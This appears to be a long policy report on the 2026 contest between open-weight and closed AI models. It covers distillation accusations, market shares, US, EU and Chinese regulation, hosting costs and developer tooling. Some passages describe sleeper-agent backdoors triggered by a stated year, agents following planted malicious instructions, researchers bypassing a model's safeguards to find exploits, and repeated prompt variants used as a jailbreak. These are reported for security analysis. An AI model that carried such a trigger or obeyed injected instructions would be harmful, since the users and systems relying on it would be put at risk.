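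The Chinese government has denied the accusations more broadly. In July it insisted the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September the Commerce Ministry said American officials' charges of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, Caixin reports.

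Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic holds the account records, and researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) complained about the lack of evidence for the claims about K3. But others have also accused Chinese companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and used intermediaries to get around the company's restrictions. Caixin reported in September that American intelligence agencies and the FBI had accused six Chinese companies of distillation. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the agencies belong to a government in a trade dispute with China, but similar accounts from several sources make it likely that extraction took place on a large scale.

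### How much of the progress distillation explains

The large number of exchanges doesn't necessarily mean that distillation had a large effect, and it can't have supplied most of the knowledge in Qwen. If each of the 29 million answers ran to 1,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected 29 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the tens of trillions that developers use in the first stage of training a leading model.

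The data Alibaba allegedly collected in the spring of 2026 could still have supplied much of its model's skill. Developers use far less data in the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason, write software and use tools, than in the earlier ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek made several smaller Qwen and Llama models much better at reasoning with only about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. Alibaba's alleged collection was about 36 times as large.

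Open models have also achieved results that imitation alone is unlikely to explain. In Artificial Analysis's October results, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat leading closed models at finding software flaws. A model trained only to copy another model would rarely surpass it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai trained the model in a large set of simulated workspaces, where other AI agents checked that each task was possible and graded the results. Z.ai did this expensive work itself, although a company could give such training a better start by using another model's answers.

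In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that distillation can't give China models equal to America's but can bring them to within a few months. The measured lag fits that claim, but it would also fit if Chinese companies had learned mostly from published research and their own experiments. Distillation has probably made open models arrive sooner and cost less, particularly in the skills that developers teach late in training, but nobody has published evidence of how many months sooner.

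The argument about investment depends on how much open developers gain from distillation. Artzi notes that if the accusations hold, open developers are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If their models then drove Anthropic and OpenAI out of business, open developers would lose the models they distill from, and progress would slow for everyone. If distillation adds only a little, the Chinese companies are a second source of investment in frontier models, and competition from them is worth more to customers in the long run.

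### Whether customers have moved

The clearest signs of competition come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models and hosts. One report cited by RedMonk put Chinese open-weight models at 4.5% of enterprise token use there in early 2025 and 63% in the summer of 2026. On 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on the site that month were open, and Chinese companies made seven of those.

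These figures exaggerate the shift in the wider market. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices and change models easily, and its data excludes purchases companies make directly from Anthropic. The figures also measure tokens rather than spending. If open models handled 63% of the tokens at 30% of the closed models' price, they would receive only about a third of the spending. Three providers still account for most API use among American enterprises.

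Customers can switch models easily on OpenRouter, and Chinese developers took most of the traffic there from far larger American companies in about 18 months. They also took traffic from each other. For these customers, open weights have widened competition a great deal. DeepSeek raised its prices two weeks after reaching first place, an early sign that someone eventually has to cover the costs of that competition.

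## Whether governments can restrict open-weight models

American companies can legally switch to cheaper Chinese models. Some officials and members of Congress want to change that, but anyone can copy published weights, and many of the best open-weight models come from companies that American and European courts can't easily reach. A national restriction therefore mainly affects law-abiding users in that country, such as a bank that wants to use Kimi K3, and can't stop a criminal who already has the weights from using them.

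Even lawful use of open-weight models is hard to detect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares them with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment, but inspectors could at least see the radios on cell towers. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without buyers ever learning where the model came from. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a news report carried by Slashdot.

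### What each measure would reach

A ban on using Chinese models would bind American companies, universities and public bodies. Large organisations would probably comply, because their lawyers and auditors would insist on it. The ban would do little to stop a programmer with a copy at home and nothing to stop hackers abroad. It would also take the models away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

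Commerce Department officials circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, using their powers over technology supply chains, but colleagues who worried about innovation blocked them, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. Such rules could also fail in court. The supply-chain powers rest on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials", an exemption judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that published model weights, which are files of numbers, deserve the same protection.

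The Commerce Department can also put a developer on its Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) explains that American suppliers then need a licence to sell to that company, and that such licences are hard to get. The list restricts sales to a company, not downloads from it, although the ChinaTechNews article describes a listing as a way to block American access to a laboratory's technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, but it still published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and users downloaded the model hundreds of thousands of times. A listing doesn't keep the weights out of the country, though it can make it harder for a developer to get American chips and may deter cautious customers.

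Governments can use their power as customers to restrict models through procurement rules. A rule against Chinese models in federal contract work would bind agencies and their suppliers, and some suppliers would drop the models everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions of a product. Companies without government business could keep using them. The rule would depend on suppliers knowing and disclosing what their products contain. An inspector could compare a suspicious weights file with known Chinese models, but only if the supplier handed over the file.

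Of these measures, only mandatory testing before release acts before copies exist. It would bind Meta, Amazon and Reflection, but an American regulator can't make Moonshot wait. If the tests caused long delays, American users would have to choose between older domestic models and newer Chinese ones that no American regulator had cleared. CAISI can still test Chinese weights after publication and warn people about them, as it did with GLM-5.3.

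Rules for hosting companies might reach more users than any rule aimed at users directly. Most people who use the largest open models rent them from a limited number of hosting companies, which regulators can identify. One proposal in Washington would have made American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability if someone compromised them. Smaller hosts might have stopped offering the models, while a large company could have avoided the rule by running them on its own servers. Regulators could also require download sites to remove the model files, but Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, outside American control.

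Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A licence requirement for an American model would have to apply before its weights are published. The United States has less influence over a Chinese model's weights than over the chips used to train its successor.

### American policy from June to December 2026

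President Trump's administration considered most of these measures in the second half of 2026 but adopted few of them. In June it issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office. On 12 June the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully against Anthropic, a closed developer, issuing the export-control directive that led the company to switch off two Claude models.

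The administration was more careful with Chinese companies. Reuters reported on 17 June that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration had not listed them, because it feared worsening relations with Beijing.

The release of Kimi K3 revived the argument in July. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it had packed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. By 20 July, Axios was reporting that several officials who had opposed stricter controls had left and that national security advocates had gained influence. Officials now preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually, through procurement rules, threats of Entity List additions and public warnings. One source called this "slower and more durable" than a ban.

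Sacks objected that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios's sources also said that major AI companies or their allies had proposed restrictions on open models to the administration every few months. Axios did not name the companies, so its report neither confirms nor refutes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never asked for a ban.

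On 4 August, five Democratic senators told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, according to the text published by Senator Warner's office (2026). Their argument was reasonable, since a customer who has seen the government take closed American models offline may value a copy that nobody can switch off. The framework that the administration produced that month for reviewing models before release left out American open-weight models, which is odd because developers can't reverse an open-weight release.

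The White House also published a technology strategy in August with 15 critical areas, one of them AI and autonomy. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the strategy's 24 pages mention neither open weights nor open-source software. The omission may mean little, since the White House called the strategy's lists incomplete and still owed a separate AI plan. On 28 August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that officials were still considering a ban on Chinese open models. Work had reportedly stalled on another order, which would have created a public-private body to supervise releases.

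In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing six Chinese developers of distillation. It recommended defences but did not forbid anyone to use the resulting weights. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation or imposed a general ban.

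The firmest action came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the rule as closing a gap in the export controls. Companies that couldn't buy the chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that Chinese developers were under pressure from both this rule and American companies' measures against distillation. The rule may delay or weaken their future models, but it doesn't affect weights they have already published.

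Four days later, the House committees published their report with 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want Congress and the administration to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want suppliers to provide an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. But these were only recommendations, and in early December American companies could still download and use most Chinese open models for ordinary business.

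### The three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals by members of Congress that would give the government power over frontier model releases. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. These provisions would apply to frontier models in general, but they would affect open-weight developers differently.

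| Proposal | Control over a release | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards | A developer could publish unless the government blocked the model |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model before release | A developer would need approval before publishing the weights |
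| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators test models inside the company against federal standards | A developer would have to pass before publishing and could be liable for harm afterwards |

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, could matter as much as its tests. If the rule also covered copies that others had altered, developers of open-weight models would face a risk they could neither monitor nor end, and insurers might refuse to cover it. If it covered only the original model, victims of a harmful modification might be able to sue only the person who made it.

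The wording of a risk test can also determine whether a developer may publish a model. *The Frontier Act* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Trahan's office, excludes from its definition of risk information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend its model by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's open model that gives the same answer. DeepSeek's own policy allows comparison with a rival's open model. The July wording would prevent developers from using one careless release to justify the next, but it could also block an American model that adds nothing to what a free Chinese one already provides.

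An earlier bill, from 2025, was more explicit about open weights. It counted open-source release as deployment and prohibited it unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That wording would settle whether posting a file counts as putting a product on the market.

None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, models as capable as today's best closed models will be free to download more than a year before those measures start. To keep out unapproved foreign models, Congress would also have to combine an approval system with duties on American hosts or users.

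### Where the European exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models wherever their developers are based. Since August 2025, these developers have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two requirements but still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

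To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict commercial use or require some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models should meet this condition, while Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open probably don't.

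The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft, even if the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A limit on training computation can therefore miss an efficient model, although the Commission may also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities.

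The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. These powers should influence Meta or Alibaba, which do a lot of business in Europe, but they matter much less to a start-up without European customers. A withdrawal order might remove a model from the main hosting sites, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

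### China's own policy

Chinese law regulates AI output shown to the Chinese public more closely than models downloaded by foreigners. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. DeepSeek set its own policy of withholding weights that it can't show to be safe, so it could change that policy.

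China's government encourages open release. According to the House committees, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning foreign users would find it hard to leave. The committees conclude that open weights are a strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

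The documents are good evidence of what Chinese officials want, but not good evidence that companies publish their weights mainly to please them. Moonshot and DeepSeek also gain customers and attention from open release, as do American companies that trail the leaders. The committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, fewer strong Chinese models would reach the United States, and American companies that had built products on earlier versions would not get the upgrades they expected. So Beijing may have more power over the future supply of Chinese weights than Washington does.

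### Whether Chinese models are a special danger

Supporters of restrictions often start with data security. In a 2025 report quoted by CyberScoop, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". That is a reasonable concern about a service that sends users' messages to China. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices. But when an American company downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, the model has no built-in connection to its developer. A rule that banned both the app and the weights would forbid the version that best protects users' data.

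Hidden behaviour is a stronger reason for caution. In 2024 researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it said 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A developer could hide something similar in published weights, and a tester who never used the trigger would see nothing wrong. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences in how Chinese models behave.

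This experiment shows that a hidden trigger is possible, not that Z.ai or Moonshot has planted one. The security company CrowdStrike came closer to testing the suspicion in 2025, when it asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs for various imagined customers. About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the request mentioned nothing political, compared with about 27% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the difference. It had no proof that DeepSeek intended this effect, and suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have caused it by accident.

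Even if the flaw is accidental, customers still get worse code. CAISI found a more ordinary weakness in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Buyers can test for that weakness and choose another model, but no amount of testing can rule out a secret trigger. That is a good reason to keep models of doubtful origin out of power grids and military systems, but a weak reason to ban them from low-risk tasks such as summarising restaurant reviews.

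The evidence of censorship is clearer. In the same assessment, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives roughly four times as often as the American models did. Since the tendency is in the weights, downloading the model doesn't remove it, but those who download it can train it out. The American company Perplexity did this with R1 in February 2025 and published the result. Many buyers won't do this, so political slant is a drawback in a school or a search engine. It matters much less in a program that sorts invoices, unless CrowdStrike's finding applies there too.

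In the most serious case in the House report, someone broke into some of South Korea's largest banks over several days in late September and early October 2026. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of harm than most earlier reports about open models, but the attacker may not have needed the weights, because DeepSeek also sells access through an API. The case gives banks a reason to improve their defences quickly. It does little to support a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, because the attacker would have ignored such a ban.

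Dependence is a more practical concern for those companies. The committees say that replacing a model can take months, and newer Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate with the developer. If new releases stopped, a company could keep running its old version but would gradually fall behind competitors. Buyers can reduce this risk by testing a second model and keeping their software able to switch to it.

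A ban would end the dependence but impose the loss immediately, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Many people who distrust Chinese models therefore want more American ones before any ban. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the House committees list an American alternative first among their recommendations. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers that meet set conditions. This could bring more American companies into the market, but the conditions would need to include serious testing, because American and Chinese hackers can misuse Ergo equally easily.

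## What the divide does to developers' tools and choices

Most of the evidence suggests that developers who build software with open AI models overlap with those who use closed ones, although people often describe them as two separate camps. If they were separate, most developers would use only one kind of model, their tools would work only with that kind, and neither camp would have much use for the other's work. A ban on Chinese models would then cut off much of the open camp and leave the closed one untouched. However, people who modify open models do some work that users of closed ones can't share.

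### What developers report using

The most direct evidence is a May 2026 survey by the research firm SlashData and Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 50% used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. The two groups therefore overlapped considerably, with 79% of developers using open models and 71% using closed ones.

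Half of the developers used only open or only closed models, but the published results don't show why. Some may follow a principle or a company rule, and others may have only one application. Geography probably explains part of it. In Greater China and the rest of East Asia, 89% used open models, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Closed models were more widely used than open ones only in South America and Western Europe, according to Mozilla.

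Of the developers who used open models, 51% had one in production, serving real users, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap was mostly at large companies. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at businesses with up to 50 employees to 73% at companies with more than 1,000, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57% at companies of every size.

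SlashData infers that the main obstacle to using open models can't be money or expertise, since large companies have more of both, and blames the work of deploying, scaling and updating the models. That fits the survey responses of developers who had given up open models, but it may not be the whole explanation. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or computing, at 27%, while 17% said the models weren't good enough. Large companies also tend to want security certifications, which closed providers usually include, so they might prefer closed models even if the tools for open ones were excellent.

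McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* surveyed people about their employers and found that 63% of the organisations used an open model, and 72% did in the technology industry. A large company counts as a user even if only one team uses an open model, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of the company's work depends on open models.

### Downloads, traffic and real use

Download counts show which open models people choose and who adapts them, but not whether the same people also use proprietary models such as Claude, which can't be downloaded. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Among models created in the final year, those from Chinese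 developers received 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers 15.8%, which put China ahead of the US for the first time. Models from individuals with no listed affiliation received 33.8%, and those from international or online groups 23.8%.

Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%. The difference may come largely from how each study counts copies. Many people download a version of Qwen or DeepSeek that someone else has compressed or converted to another format, and in Longpre and colleagues' ranking those downloads count toward whoever repackaged the model. Three such groups received more than 22% of recent downloads. If Hugging Face counts them toward the original developer instead, China's share would rise sharply. Developers also often build on Chinese models. They have made more derivatives of Alibaba's models than of Google's and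 Meta's combined, and over 200,000 models on Hugging Face carry a Qwen tag.

Some downloads involve no real use. vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads OPT-125M when its developers test changes, though hardly anyone otherwise uses this small, old model. Longpre and colleagues therefore based their main comparisons on models less than a year old. Download counts can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it.

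The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, far fewer than Kimi K3 and few enough to run on a laptop. People use models of that size to search, tag and process documents, and few of them would otherwise have paid Anthropic to do it. High download numbers are therefore weak evidence that developers are abandoning closed models.

The widely repeated claim that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads also seems to be a mistake. Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* both make this claim, but Longpre and colleagues give the same share, 49.6%, for 2,875 models, counting every model that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any of 265 weeks. Downloads are still highly concentrated, but across about 14 times as many models.

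Marketplaces record actual requests, but hobbyists may make many of them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter. According to *2025 AI Ecosystem*, a summary of the study, role-play made up more than half of the tokens that open models processed there. Some of that traffic may come from companies that sell chatbot companions, but much of it probably comes from people entertaining themselves, so it is poor evidence of what a bank or hospital uses.

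Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service whose customers are more likely to be professional developers. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 7% of the service's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. That is good evidence of rapid change among web developers, though a few very heavy users can shift a share measured in tokens.

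Estimates for the whole market are lower, and they disagree. When Mozilla announced its report, it said open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use, but the Open Source Initiative, citing the same report, puts them at 20% of tokens. Both put the open share of revenue at 4%. Customers may therefore be sending much of their routine work to open models while spending nearly all their money on closed ones.

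### What it takes to run GLM-5.3

A developer who wants full independence has to run the model as well as download it. For GLM-5.3, that requires a server few individuals own. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* puts the number of weights at about 753 billion, based on the file for GLM-5.2, which has the same design. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the weights alone need:

753 billion weights × 1 byte ≈ 753 GB

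GLM-5.3 uses only about 39 billion of its parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in fast memory. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, in this case 256. For each token, the model chooses eight of them in addition to one that it always uses. It may choose a different eight for the next token, so the rest have to be in memory too.

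The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out processors, estimates 80 to 160 GB for a context of a million tokens. That would bring the total to between 833 and 913 GB. Nvidia's H200, a processor for data centres, has 141 GB of memory. Six could barely hold the weights, and vLLM's guide to GLM-5.3 recommends eight, which have 1,128 GB in total.

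Storing each weight less precisely reduces the requirement:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights alone | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 1,507 GB | More than one eight-processor server |
| 8 | About 753 GB | Eight H200s |
| 4 | About 377 GB | Four H200s |

In practice the savings can be smaller. One 4-bit version takes 465 GB because it compresses only part of the model. Cornelißen estimates a minimum of 217 GB, which works out to little more than two bits per weight, and compression that heavy usually makes a model less accurate.

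On 27 November 2026, Spheron charged $38.96 an hour to rent eight H200s, or about $28,000 for a month of continuous use. Z.ai's API charges $4.40 per million output tokens. Counting output alone, a developer would have to generate about 6.4 billion tokens a month before renting became cheaper. API customers also pay for input, so a developer with long prompts would reach that point sooner.

Spheron itself calculates that a server becomes cheaper than the API above 3.36 billion tokens a month, based on a lower August price for servers that the customer can lose at short notice. But it also expects such a server to produce about 175 tokens a second, or about 450 million a month. To break even, the server would have to produce more than seven times as many by answering many requests at once, and most developers don't have enough steady work for that.

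Hosting companies get that supply by combining requests from many customers, so most developers who want a model this large rent it from one of them. These developers depend on their host much as a closed provider's customers depend on that provider, but they can switch hosts and keep the same model. A Claude customer can choose among Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but Anthropic decides which Claude models all three offer.

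Smaller models are much easier to run independently. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion weights, fits on four H200 GPUs. A model with 406 million weights, the median size in Longpre and colleagues' data for 2025, needs less than one gigabyte of memory at 16 bits per weight.

### How an API customer can lose access

An API removes most of the work of running a model, because the provider buys the processors and installs the updates. But leaving that provider becomes harder over time, as the developer tailors prompts to one model, tests the product against its answers and adds features that rival models don't support.

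The export-control order of June 2026 made this dependence visible. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the situation a fragile truce.

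Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Even so, it added a filter before restoring customers' access. The filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

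Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the suspension mattered more as a warning. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, wrote that the suspension was speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to obtain AI that nobody else could switch off. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) added that Anthropic's sudden rule changes had made developers doubt whether to build on any single proprietary provider.

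One of those changes came on 9 June, when Anthropic began storing the prompts and answers of its most capable models for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that this overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, and that they could not opt out. A business that had promised clients that no outsider would store their data might have had to avoid the models.

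Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can't be identified from a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A system that deletes each request immediately can't detect the pattern. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can examine those that its automated systems flag.

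In September, after discussions with more than 100 customers, Anthropic softened the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which companies can keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans those records and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Some of the largest American banks helped design Anthropic's system, so the episode shows that big customers can negotiate over such rules, but not that a small start-up could.

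### The dispute over coding tools

Programmers usually work with a coding model through a harness, a program that shows the model their files, runs the commands it proposes and returns the results. Anthropic makes its own harness, Claude Code, but many people prefer open-source ones such as OpenCode. Some connected to customers' flat-rate Claude subscriptions by identifying themselves as Claude Code, until Anthropic blocked them in January 2026. An Anthropic engineer said the tools caused errors the company couldn't diagnose, according to VentureBeat. Many customers suspected the real reason was cost. One pointed out that a month of use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices, while the Max subscription cost $200.

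In April, Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering outside agents such as OpenClaw, which can work around the clock, this time citing capacity. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). A flat price works when most customers use the service for only part of the day, so it can lose money on these agents.

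In February, Google restricted the accounts of subscribers who connected OpenClaw to its Antigravity coding service. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* reports that Google DeepMind's Varun Mohan said a surge in use had made the service worse for other customers. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google restored the accounts on 27 February but kept the ban on outside tools, and told developers who wanted them to use an API key instead.

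Anthropic later retreated. In May it announced separate monthly credits for outside tools, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. Zed, which makes a code editor, called this a major cost increase for heavy users of agents. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to start, so outside tools continued to draw on ordinary subscription limits. Some plans have included API credits since October, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

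Throughout the dispute, developers could use Claude in other harnesses if they paid API prices. Anthropic and Google withheld a discount, and their explanation about capacity is plausible. But a large enough discount can steer customers toward the provider's own harness, where the provider can make it harder to switch to another company's model.

Developers who lost access to one closed provider often found it easiest to switch to another. OpenCode's creator soon announced that the company was working with OpenAI to let customers use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode. Earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose most of its direct access to Claude, and Windsurf promoted Google's Gemini as a stable alternative. Both cases are good reasons to have a second supplier, but that supplier doesn't have to offer open weights.

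Anthropic has also cut off direct competitors. It revoked OpenAI's API access in August 2025, and xAI's staff lost access to Claude in January 2026. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product.

### Tools that work with both

Few tools force developers to choose between open and closed models. Many programs that run open models accept requests in the format OpenAI designed for its API. The example program for GLM-5.3 in vLLM's guide uses OpenAI's software library with the address of the developer's own server. An application written for GPT may therefore need only a new address and model name to send requests to GLM-5.3.

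The main code editors also work with both open and closed models. Hugging Face lists VS Code and Cursor among those that do, and Zed can run Claude Code through a protocol that other agents also use. Even a harness from a company with closed models can run an open one. Z.ai reports that its open model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 inside Claude Code and 81.0 inside another harness.

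Routers make it easy to use several models in one product. OpenRouter offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers through a single connection, so an application can send routine requests to a cheap open model and difficult ones to Claude. Gillin reports that companies are learning to match models to tasks instead of abandoning frontier models. Developers that publish some models and sell others, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, also encourage customers to combine open and proprietary models.

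But a shared format doesn't make models interchangeable. GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort, "low", "high" and "max", and treats any other setting as "max". An application that asks for "medium", a common setting for OpenAI's models, would still work but would get GLM-5.3's slowest and most expensive reasoning. Models also format tool requests differently, and vLLM has to translate them. So developers need to test each model before switching to it.

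### Work that doesn't carry over

People who modify weights come closest to being a separate community. Extra weights trained for Qwen and compressed copies of DeepSeek are useless to a Claude customer. Much of this work comes from outside large companies. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

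But these people still have ties to commercial developers. More than 30% of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts on Hugging Face, and many businesses run models that volunteers have compressed. Work on harnesses and routers also helps both groups, since an improvement to OpenCode can help developers whichever model they use with it.

A few companies are buying the services that connect the two groups. In August 2026, Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion, and in September, Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion. A developer who avoids depending on one model provider may depend on one router or download site instead. Downloaded models would keep working if Hugging Face changed its rules, but developers would have to find new models and updates elsewhere.

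## How the divide changes research and collaboration

The choice between open and closed models limits researchers more than most software developers. A company that switches from Claude to GLM-5.3 mainly cares whether its product still works, but a researcher also has to know exactly which model produced a result and may need to look inside the model or retrain it. Many research papers still use both open and closed models.

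### Which research needs the weights

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) sort studies by what the researcher hopes to conclude. They define a closed model as a product that shows its users only text.

| Aim | With a closed model | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
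| Produce an answer that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the provider keeps the version fixed | Yes |
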